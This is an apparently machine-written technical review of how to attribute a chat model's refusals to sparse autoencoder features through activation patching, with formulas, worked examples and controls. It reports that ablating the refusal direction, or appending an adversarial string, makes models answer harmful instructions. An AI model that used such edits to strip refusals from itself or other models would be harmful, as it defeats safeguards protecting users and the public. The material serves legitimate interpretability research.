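# Attributing a Language Model's Refusals to Sparse Autoencoder Features by Patching Along Decoder Directions

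## Refusal, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

When a chat model refuses a request, any of several concepts it computed from the request could have caused the refusal. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car and the model replies that it cannot help. The model may have detected theft, damage to property, or only danger in general. The reply may give a reason, but its wording is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can begin to refuse before it produces a justification.

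Researchers look for better evidence in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks such a vector into a few active parts, called features, many of which people can describe in a word or two. A researcher changes one feature, runs the rest of the model on the changed vector, and checks whether the model still refuses. If the change affects the refusal, the feature is a candidate cause.

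Refusal here means declining a request because of what it asks for, usually something harmful. After the initial training on text, developers train chat models to refuse such requests. Declining because the model does not know the answer is a different behaviour, called knowledge abstention.

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, layer $l$ updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

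$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the vector at each position, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something in between cancels it.

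Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space: the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction, which belong to the chat template (the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's). Then they subtracted one average from the other:

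$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

This "difference in means" gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position. The team used held-out instructions to select one candidate per model, based on how well it induced refusal when added and prevented it when removed, with little change to the model's output on harmless requests. They excluded the last layers, where a direction might only block the particular word that refusals begin with.

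They tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They also made the opposite edit, projecting the direction out by subtracting each activation's component along $r$. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After this edit, they refused far fewer, and a safety classifier marked many more replies as unsafe.

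These results made the refusal direction the starting point for most later work. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they picked each vector for having these very effects. They tested the vectors on separate instructions, so the effects are real, but this shows that such a direction exists and leaves open whether it is the only one. They call the work an existence proof, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

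It is also unclear what the direction represents. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in content as well as in the response they get, so the subtraction could pick up either. Arditi and colleagues concede that their vector might stand for "harm" or "danger", and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same construction but calls the result a harmfulness direction. One remedy is to hold harm fixed, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) does by subtracting the average over harmful prompts the model answers from the average over harmful prompts it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) likewise contrasts refused requests with answered ones, in the newer model OLMo-3. The refusal direction in that model has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model, before any chat training (1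 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Most of what the direction captures therefore seems to come from the later training.

An experiment by Arditi and colleagues partly addresses the doubt. Certain strings of text, appended to a harmful request, make a model answer it. The experiment tested only one such string, in one small Qwen model. The string lowered the activation along $r$ to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The harmful words were still in the prompt, which suggests that $r$ tracks the refusal more closely than the content. But the string also drew the attention of the important components away from the instruction, so the model may have taken in less of the harmful content.

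Lee, Breck and Arditi drew a rough three-stage picture from this work in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025). In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads the signal across token positions. Later layers read the signal and, if it is strong enough, produce the text of a refusal. The 2024 experiments concern how the model writes along the refusal direction and leave the first and third stages mostly unexplained. Distinguishing a refusal over theft from a refusal over violence also requires a finer set of directions, because a single number along $r$ cannot separate them.

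### Sparse autoencoders

Individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret as concepts because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal to one another, and that this works because only a few concepts are active at once. If this is right, it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a large set of vectors such that each activation is a combination of only a few of them.

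An SAE does this. Given an activation $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

The encoder, on the left, produces one number $f_i$ per feature, called the feature's activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these to exactly zero. The simplest version, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a threshold. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, which detects the feature. The decoder then rebuilds the model's activation by adding up the decoder vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by its $f_i$. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part the decoder fails to rebuild.

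Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their SAEs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes any feature activation, so the network learns to reconstruct each $x$ from few features. A larger $\alpha$ gives sparser and less accurate reconstructions. In this early work, each feature used the same vector for its encoder and decoder. Later SAEs usually learn the two separately, so they differ. Later SAEs are also wider. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses public SAEs with 32 times as many features as activation dimensions for Gemma-2-2B, and 8 times as many for Llama-3.1-8B.

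If feature $i$ rises by $\delta$ and everything else stays fixed, including the error, the activation changes by exactly $\delta\, d_i$. Editing a feature is therefore the same as moving the residual stream, which is the input to later layers, along that feature's decoder vector. This change does not depend on the encoder vector. Each $d_i$ is also in the same space as the refusal direction $r$, so a researcher can compare the two by their angle. Finding $r$ requires someone to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, whereas training produces thousands of decoder vectors without any labels, and people describe each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

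Some evidence suggests that decoder directions are good units for editing activations. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which the model has to supply the name of the person receiving something, and edited activations to make the output match that for a version with a different name. Edits along decoder vectors got equally close with fewer and smaller changes than edits along principal components, the directions of greatest variance.

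None of this guarantees a good feature for refusal. The loss does not measure refusal, and any signal that the SAE misses ends up in $\varepsilon$, which feature-level edits cannot change. This may happen to refusal in practice. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* places the refusal direction in OLMo-3 among the directions along which activations vary least, and reconstructing such a direction badly adds little to an SAE's squared-error loss.

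### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a candidate direction matters by activation patching. They replace an internal value with the value from a run on another input and observe how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list values that can be patched, from the whole residual stream at one position to a single SAE feature.

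A matched pair of requests shows how it works. Yeo and colleagues give the example of a request for the steps to build a bomb, paired with the same sentence ending in "cake". The first reply opens with "I", as in "I am sorry", and the second with "Here". The experiment then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out for the general case:

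1. Run the model on the refused request and save its activations.
2. Run it on the answered request and record the output.
3. Run it on the answered request again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value from the refused request.

If $m$ is some measure of refusal, the effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{answered}}}{m_{\text{refused}} - m_{\text{answered}}}$$

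In a made-up example where $m$ is $-4$ on the cake request and $6$ on the bomb request, a patch that raises $m$ on the cake request to $1$ has an effect of $5/10$, or one half. In real studies, researchers repeat the patching across layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than rely on a single patch (*PatchLens*, 2026). Doing this for an SAE with tens of thousands of features takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start with gradient-based estimates (attribution).

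A value from the cake request can also be patched into the bomb request. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, putting a value from the refused request into the answered one tests whether that value is sufficient to cause the behaviour, while putting a value from the answered request into the refused one tests whether the original value was necessary. Suppose a model refuses only when one component detects a weapon and another detects a request for instructions. Adding either signal alone to the cake request does nothing, but disrupting either one in the bomb request stops the refusal. A researcher who patched only into the cake request would conclude that neither component matters.

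The choice of pair needs as much thought as the choice of patch, because patching can only find what differs between the two requests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where the model handles the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates where it handles the language. The bomb and cake requests differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a feature for explosives and a feature for refusing could both show an effect, and patching with this pair would not distinguish them. It would also miss a component that responds to any request for instructions, because both prompts contain one.

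Ablation is simpler: it sets the value to zero or to an average and needs no second prompt. But it may put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem when they tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping in similar words. The peak in the middle layers' importance was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise breaks the model's ordinary mechanisms, and they recommend swapping.

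### Measuring refusal

So far $m$ has stood for some measure of refusal. Researchers measure refusal at the first word of the reply, inside the model before the reply begins, or over the whole reply, and each choice can mislead.

The measure of refusal that takes the least compute uses only the first token of the response. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, so they summed the probabilities of those opening tokens to get $P$ and used the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Log-odds avoid a distortion that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in plain probabilities, where the same contribution from a component can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. But for several models the only opening token counted is "I", which can also open a helpful answer. Yeo and colleagues call the measure a proxy,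 and their results support this. When they ranked all features in Gemma-2-2B by estimated effect on the opening token, the top ones often had to do with creativity or programming syntax.

Another measure is the projection of the activations on the refusal direction $r$. Lee, Breck and Arditi measured how far the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B extends along $r$ at layer 15, at the last token before the reply. This gives a smooth number without generating any text, so it suits a search through many features. However, it depends on what $r$ represents, which is open to doubt. It is also measured before the later layers have processed the activations, so a patch can raise the projection and leave the reply unchanged. For this reason, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* uses the projection to test whether harmfulness is decodable from the activations,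 and changes in the replies to test whether the direction affects refusal.

The remaining option is to measure refusal in the full reply, which is what users see. The oldest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Its accuracy depends heavily on the models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends it for harmless prompts that sound harmful, citing a study in which it came close to human judgement, but also notes that it relies on standard refusal wording, which models without chat training do not reliably produce. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) got a much worse result on 200 replies from 32 models. Phrase matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in less direct language, though 93% of the replies it flagged were refusals. Counting stock phrases can therefore greatly underestimate refusals, and an edit that only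 changes the style of a refusal can appear to remove it.

Refusal is also harder to measure in edited models, because the edit can damage them. Yeo and colleagues pushed features to extreme values in Llama and got replies such as "the" repeated over and over. Phrase matching counts such a reply as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase. Safety classifiers, which judge whether a text is harmful, do not reliably fix this. In their appendix, Yeo and colleagues report that Llama Guard often flagged nonsense as unsafe, but in the main text they describe the opposite error, low risk scores for incoherent output. They switched to a classifier that checks whether the reply does what the request asked.

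Measures of refusal can disagree about a single reply. Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat. It began "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. The opening-word measure for Llama-3 counts "I" as a sign of refusal, but phrase matching detects no refusal and the safety classifier detects nothing harmful. They also show the reverse case, in which a model says it cannot help and then does.

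Most recent studies use another language model to judge whether a reply is a refusal. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o matched the human consensus on 94% of replies, which is about as high as one could hope for when the two human annotators agreed with each other on only 90.5%. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 replies, and it erred more often by reporting refusals that were not there than by missing real ones. Part of the disagreement comes from how refusal is defined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written rules for hard cases, which count vague deflections and on-topic answers stripped of usable detail as refusals, and requests for clarification as ambiguous. Another team could reasonably choose different rules and report a different refusal rate from the same replies.

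Whether a model refuses can also depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents models whose refusals vary across random seeds and sampling temperatures. Arditi and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues both avoid this variation by having the model always pick the most probable next token, though that yields only one of the replies a user might get.

For patches on single features, the bigger problem is that a full reply is scored only as a refusal or not. Several features may each push the model part of the way towards refusing. Patching any one of them may not change the outcome and so score zero, while patching a feature that happens to sit at the threshold is credited with the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring and find binary measures better suited to confirming a hypothesis. Yeo and colleagues follow roughly that order,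 first using the opening token to find candidate features and then judging full replies to see whether those features affect refusal.

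## How a patch along one decoder vector is made

A patch on a single feature moves the residual stream along that feature's decoder vector and leaves everything else at that point in the model as it was. Let $r$ now stand for the residual-stream vector at one token position (rather than for the refusal direction), $d$ for the feature's decoder vector and $a$ for its activation. The edit takes four steps:

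1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and read $a$ from $r$ with the encoder.
2. Choose a target value $a^*$, such as zero, or the value the feature takes on another prompt.
3. Replace $r$ with $r' = r + (a^* - a)\,d$.
4. Run the remaining layers on $r'$ and measure refusal.

A feature's activation differs from token to token, so the researcher has to read $a$ at every patched position. Cunningham and colleagues used this edit in their experiments with swapped names, adding one such term for each feature they patched.

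### Writing only the change

A more obvious method would be to change the feature's value inside the SAE, decode all the features, and put the result in place of $r$. But the SAE's output $\hat{r}$ equals $r - \varepsilon$, so the substitution gives

$$\hat{r} + (a^* - a)\,d \;=\; r - \varepsilon + (a^* - a)\,d$$

Replacing $r$ with the edited reconstruction removes the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ as well as changing the feature, so a change in the reply could come from either. Adding only the feature's change along its decoder vector to $r$ avoids this, because the error, the decoder's bias and the contributions of all other features remain unchanged in $r'$.

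The loss can be large even without a patch. Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a small model, Pythia-70M, with their SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, likewise found that removing the errors from the residual stream severely impaired models' ability to match verbs to their subjects. Keeping $\varepsilon$ also matters in a study of refusal because it may contain part of the refusal signal.

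Researchers implement the edit in two ways, which give the same $r'$ for a step of the same size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues split the activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into reconstruction and error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) skips the decoding and adds the decoder vector directly to the residual stream.

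### Four edits on one activation

The formula leaves $a^*$ open, and some common edits do not use the feature's activation at all. A small example shows how far they can differ. Take an activation with three coordinates and a feature with no bias:

$$r = (2, 1, 0), \qquad d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), \qquad w = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$$

The feature's activation is $w \cdot r = 1.5$, where $w$ is the encoder vector. The decoder vector $d$ has length 1, so the projection of $r$ onto it is $d \cdot r = 2.0$. The last column of the table gives the value the encoder computes from the edited vector.

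| Edit | Formula | Edited vector | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature | $r - a\,d$ | $(1.1, -0.2, 0)$ | 0.45 |
| Project out $d$ | $r - (d \cdot r)\,d$ | $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | 0.10 |
| Steer by 4 | $r + 4d$ | $(4.4, 4.2, 0)$ | 4.30 |
| Copy a value of 4 | $r + (4 - a)\,d$ | $(3.5, 3, 0)$ | 3.25 |

Zeroing removes 1.5 units of $d$ and projecting out removes 2.0. The extra 0.5 comes from the parts of other features' decoder vectors, the bias and the error that lie along $d$. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are many more features than dimensions. Zeroing therefore tests only the contribution that the SAE assigns to this feature, while projecting out tests the activation's entire component along $d$.

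The two edits differ even more when the feature is off. On the activation $(2, -2, 0)$ the encoder outputs 0, so zeroing the feature does nothing. But the activation's projection on $d$ is $-0.4$, so projecting out $d$ changes the activation to $(2.24, -1.68, 0)$. Projecting out $d$ at every token therefore changes the activations at many tokens where the feature was never active. The refusal direction has no encoder, so Arditi and colleagues could only project it out or add it. With an SAE feature, the researcher has to choose between zeroing the feature and projecting out its decoder direction.

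Zeroing a single SAE feature is less likely than other ablations to create an unnatural state, because zero is the feature's usual value. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1 million to 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Marks and colleagues zero features when they have only one input to work with, and copy values from one input to the other when they have a pair.

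Steering adds the same amount of $d$ whatever the feature's activation. Clamping sets the activation to the same value at every token, so the amount added varies. Clamping to 4 adds 2.5 units where the activation is 1.5, adds 4 where it is 0, and subtracts 2 where it is 6. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamps features in the small model Phi-3 Mini to make it refuse more unsafe prompts. However, *AxBench* (2025) tested steering towards many different concepts and found that clamping did worse on average than adding.

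Both edits allow values that no input would produce. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting effects, sometimes to negative values, which the encoder never outputs. They typically tried values between $-10$ and $10$ times a feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. They guessed that ordinary values had so little effect because a feature normally appears together with several related ones, and they were changing only one.

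Copying takes $a^*$ from a matched input, called the donor. If the feature reads 4 at the corresponding token of a refused request, the patch writes 4 into the answered one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, do this for groups of 6 or 12 features at once, using pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. At each position $t$ they add

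$$v_t = \sum_{i \in G} \left(a_{i,t}^{\text{donor}} - a_{i,t}\right) d_i$$

where $G$ is the group. The tokens of the two inputs have to line up, which is easy for the bomb and cake requests and hard for two requests that merely share a topic. Copying at least guarantees that some real text gave the feature its new value. The edited vector as a whole may still be one that no text would produce, because the feature now has the donor's value and everything else has the recipient's.

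### Requested and achieved values

The last row of the table has an oddity. The patch requested 4, but the encoder reads only 3.25 from the edited vector. The cause is that the patch writes along $d$ and the encoder reads along $w$. One unit of $d$ raises the reading by $w \cdot d = 0.7$, so a step of 2.5 units raises it by 1.75. As long as the feature stays active,

$$a_{\text{achieved}} = a + (w \cdot d)(a^* - a)$$

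Dividing the step by $w \cdot d$, called the gain, corrects the shortfall. The step becomes $2.5 / 0.7 \approx 3.57$ units, the edited vector is about $(4.14, 3.86, 0)$, and the encoder's reading is 4. The same shortfall occurs when zeroing the feature. Subtracting 1.5 units of $d$ leaves a reading of 0.45, and bringing the reading to zero takes about 2.14 units.

Cunningham and colleagues did not have this problem, because their encoder and decoder share vectors of length 1, which makes the gain exactly 1. When the vectors are separate, the gain can be far from 1. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in public SAEs. The average was about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in its early layers. It was well below the Gemma values throughout Llama-3.1-8B. The gain also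 depends on the two vectors' lengths, so it can be far from the cosine.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, calculated a gain of about 0.28 for a feature in Gemma 2 2B-IT that is more active on names the model does not know. Steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer on the grounds that it doesn't know. An earlier study had steered by adding 400 units of $d$, which by this calculation raises the encoder's score by only about 113. To set the feature to a chosen value, Che and Li made the step about 3.5 times as long as the uncorrected formula would. The median result was 15.45 for a target of 15.54, and 116.9 for a target of 117.8.

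When a feature is inactive, the encoder outputs 0, but the score before the threshold may be well below 0. Suppose the feature in the example has a score of $-3$, as it does on the activation $(-4, -2, 0)$. Trying to set the feature to 4 by adding 4 units of $d$ raises the score by only 2.8, to $-0.2$, so the feature stays off. An experimenter who did not check this would record that setting the feature to 4 had no downstream effect, although it never reached 4. The step has to be calculated from the score, as Che and Li do. Raising the score from $-3$ to 4 takes $7 / 0.7 = 10$ units.

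The corrected step is not always the right one, because later layers take their input from the residual stream, not from the encoder's output. If the donor's feature value is 4, the SAE's reconstruction of the donor contains 4 units of $d$. The uncorrected patch brings the recipient to the same 4 units, so it matches what the feature writes. Matching the encoder's output instead, as the corrected patch does, takes about 5.07 units, because other parts of the donor's activation that point along $w$ also contributed to its feature value, and the patch has to make up for their absence with more of $d$. Che and Li found that the way a value is written changes the measured effect on behaviour, so a study should report which it used.

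When a patch changes several features, dividing each step by its own gain no longer works, because changing one feature also shifts the readings of the others. If $\Delta_j$ is the step for feature $j$, the score of feature $k$ changes by $\sum_j (w_k \cdot d_j)\,\Delta_j$. Che and Li search for a change to the residual stream that gives all the requested readings at once. In a set of 147 features for grammatical agreement, this left almost no error, while the average error of the plain decoder formula was as high as 0.21.

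### Layer, tokens and number of features

The same $d$ and $a^*$ can give different results depending on where the patch is applied. The SAE limits the choice of layer, since its encoder computes $a$ properly only at the layer it was trained on. When SAEs exist for many layers, the researcher has to pick one. A patch applied too late doesn't affect computation that has already used the feature, while an early patch leaves more layers in which the model can rebuild what the patch removed.

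In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi patch at layer 5, ten layers before the one where they measure refusal. They call the choice arbitrary, though they wanted a layer that was neither very early nor close to the measurement layer. Layer numbering can also cause mistakes. Che and Li point out that the same location is numbered 15 in one paper and 14 in the SAE release it relied on, because the vector that leaves one layer is the vector that enters the next.

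The choice of token positions can matter more than the choice of formula. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction to prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. They then compared two edits on 100 prompts. Setting the projection to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusal by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. Removing the same direction at every layer and position lowered it by 45 points. A small effect at a single token is weak evidence that a direction is unimportant, because the same signal may be at many other tokens.

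Zhang and colleagues leave the first and last tokens of the prompt unpatched. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so any effect they measure must have reached that position from earlier tokens through attention. A patch at the last token would skip that step and act more directly on the output.

A related choice is whether to continue the patch while the model writes its reply. Lee, Breck and Arditi patch only the prompt, to change how the model represents the request without directly pushing the words it produces. The patch can still influence the whole reply, because generated tokens attend to the prompt. Templeton and colleagues patch every position. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does too, including the tokens of the chat template. If the model refuses when every position is patched, the feature may have changed how the model represents the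 request, or it may only have made refusal words more likely at each step. Copying from a donor is also awkward when the patch continues into the reply, since the two replies soon diverge and their tokens no longer correspond.

The relative strength of a fixed step also varies between tokens. In the Qwen model that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines, the residual-stream vector averages about 1,577 in length on prompt tokens and about 840 on generated ones, so a step of 1,000 is 63% of the average length on prompt tokens and 119% on generated ones. Later layers rescale the whole vector before they use it, so a step that large also shrinks the relative share of everything else in the vector.

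Patching one feature gives the clearest attribution, but it may separate that feature from related ones that normally appear with it. Patching a set keeps them together but doesn't show which member mattered, and it usually makes the edit larger. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steers with a set by adding the features' unit decoder vectors and multiplying the sum by one number. If four such vectors are at right angles to one another, their sum is twice as long as any one of them, so part of any extra effect may come from size alone.

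### Controls

The simplest control is to set $a^* = a$, so that the formula adds zero and the model's output should stay exactly the same. If the output changes, either the code has a mistake or it is replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. In the second case, the change measures how much the substitution alone disturbs the model. Che and Li run such controls and also re-encode the activation after each edit. They report no result for an edit if the achieved value falls outside a preset tolerance of the requested one.

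A patch also needs a comparison with features that have no known connection to refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature brought refusal close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, and attributes this to general disruption of the model. Without that control, a drop in refusal from a chosen feature could be mistaken for an effect specific to that feature. In Lee, Breck and Arditi's experiments on raising refusal, by contrast, randomly chosen features moved the projection on the refusal direction less than the selected features did.

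A random feature is a poor control for zeroing, however, because it is almost certainly inactive on the prompt, so zeroing it does nothing. Liu and Deng instead compared each feature with another from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. They tested features whose decoder vectors favour a coherent group of words, and measured how much zeroing each one changed the logit of its top word (the score the model gives that word before turning scores into probabilities). Across 16 layers of two models, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for these features and 0.13 or less for the comparison features.

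Part of that gap may come from the size of the edits. Zeroing a feature removes $a\,d$, and Liu and Deng matched the length of $d$ but not $a$. They also tested each feature on the text that activates it most, where $a$ is highest. Che and Li's control for their set of grammar features is easier to interpret. Patching the set moved the preference between singular and plural verbs by about 7 logits, while random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates moved it by 0.28 to 0.65. The real set's edit was only about twice as large, so size is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten times.

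A single random feature can be unusual, so it is better to use several as controls. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses only one, at the same strength, but adds random directions, five across a range of strengths and 50 at the main strength. Random directions show what any push of that length does to the model, while random features show the effect of a push along a direction that the SAE found in the model's activations.

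There is more than one way to match the strength of two patches, and Zhang and colleagues show that the choice can reverse a result. An SAE's encoder assigns values to its features, but a standard fitting method can find other values for the same active features that rebuild the activation at least as well. A patch built from these refitted values differs slightly from the encoder's patch. On 304 inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's patch made the donor's verb form overtake the recipient's in 175 cases. When the team scaled the refitted patch to the same total length, it failed in 11 of these cases and succeeded in one new one. When they instead scaled it to shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, every outcome matched that of the encoder's patch.

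Matching the output in this way requires the model's response to the input under test, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, matching the patch's length separately at each token, rather than matching the output, came closest to the encoder's result. Both experiments concern grammar and measure a difference between two logits. For refusal, a patch near the threshold could flip a reply from refusing to answering because of how its length was set, which is a good reason to report results at several strengths.

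## How features are scored before they are patched

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each feature, which is too many for a whole SAE. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses an SAE with 2 million features. A study that only zeroes features can skip the inactive ones, but a search for features that would raise refusal has to include them. Researchers therefore score every feature with a method that takes little computation, then patch only the highest-scoring ones.

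Four scores are common, and they can rank the same features very differently. In the formulas below, $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token, $v$ is the refusal direction, and $d_i$ and $a_i$ are the decoder vector and activation of feature $i$.

### Decoder directions and activation differences

One score compares the feature's decoder vector with the refusal direction by their angle:

$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

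A high cosine means that the feature writes along the refusal direction whenever it is active. Once $v$ is known, calculating the cosine requires no further runs of the model. But the cosine doesn't account for how active the feature is on real prompts or what later layers do. A feature for theft could have a decoder vector at right angles to $v$ and still cause a refusal, if a later layer detects the feature and writes along $v$ in response. The doubts about what $v$ represents also apply to the score.

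Another score uses only activations. It is the feature's average over refused prompts minus its average over answered ones:

$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{refused}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{refused}}} a_i(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{answered}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{answered}}} a_i(p)$$

A prompt has many tokens, so the researcher has to reduce a feature's activations on it to one number, $a_i(p)$. Yeo and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, because averaging over the tokens selected features with much less effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues instead measure how often a feature is active on refused harmful prompts and subtract how often it is active on answered harmless ones. They record activations only at the position where the model is about to respond, so features tied to the decision tend to score higher than features for particular words earlier in the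 prompt. Counting also ignores how strongly a feature activates, so a feature at 1 on every harmless prompt and 6 on every harmful one scores zero, while a feature that is off on every harmless prompt and barely on for every harmful one gets the maximum score.

Both versions measure correlation. If the refused prompts mention explosives and the answered ones do not, a feature for explosives scores high whether or not the refusal depends on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example that appears to involve knowledge abstention. It ranks features in several ways, including by decoder direction and by activation difference, and labels these rankings correlational. Only one of the features that make up the direction writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. That feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers.

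Picking features because they are highly active has a similar weakness. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) tests ways of selecting a model's own neurons, rather than SAE features, and zeroes the selected ones. Neurons with the highest average activation mostly had no specific role in refusal, and zeroing them made the model refuse less. When the selection used attribution, the edited models often refused harmful prompts about hate and crime and rarely refused harmless prompts.

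### Slopes and attribution

The other two scores use the model's response. Let $R$ be a continuous measure of refusal, such as the log-odds of the opening tokens or the projection on the refusal direction at a later layer. The slope of $R$ along a feature's decoder vector is

$$g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $\nabla_x R$, a vector the same size as $x$. Taking its dot product with each decoder vector gives the slope for every feature in the SAE.

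The cosine is a special case of this slope. If $R$ is the projection of $x$ on $v$, with no layers in between, the gradient is $v / \lVert v \rVert$, and $g_i$ equals $\cos(d_i, v)$ for a decoder vector of length 1. When $R$ is measured at a later layer, the slope also includes the effect of the layers in between on the feature, so the theft feature from the earlier example can now get a high score.

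A slope still does not depend directly on how active the feature is. Attribution multiplies it by the change in activation that a patch would make:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (d_i \cdot \nabla_x R)\,(a_i^* - a_i)$$

This is a first-order Taylor estimate of the patch. The patch moves the residual stream to $x' = x + (a_i^* - a_i)\,d_i$, and for a small enough move,

$$R(x') \approx R(x) + \nabla_x R \cdot (x' - x) = R(x) + (a_i^* - a_i)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x R)$$

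The last term is the attribution, so the score is in the same units as the effect of an exact patch. A forward pass on each prompt in a pair gives the two activations, and a backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch gives the gradient. These three passes are enough to score every feature at every token of the pair.

If the patch zeroes the feature, $a_i^* = 0$ and the estimated drop in $R$ is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x R)$. A March 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies this formula to the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It scores the features active on "Jordan" by their effect on the gap between the logits for "basketball" and "golf", and identifies features for basketball, baseball and tennis.

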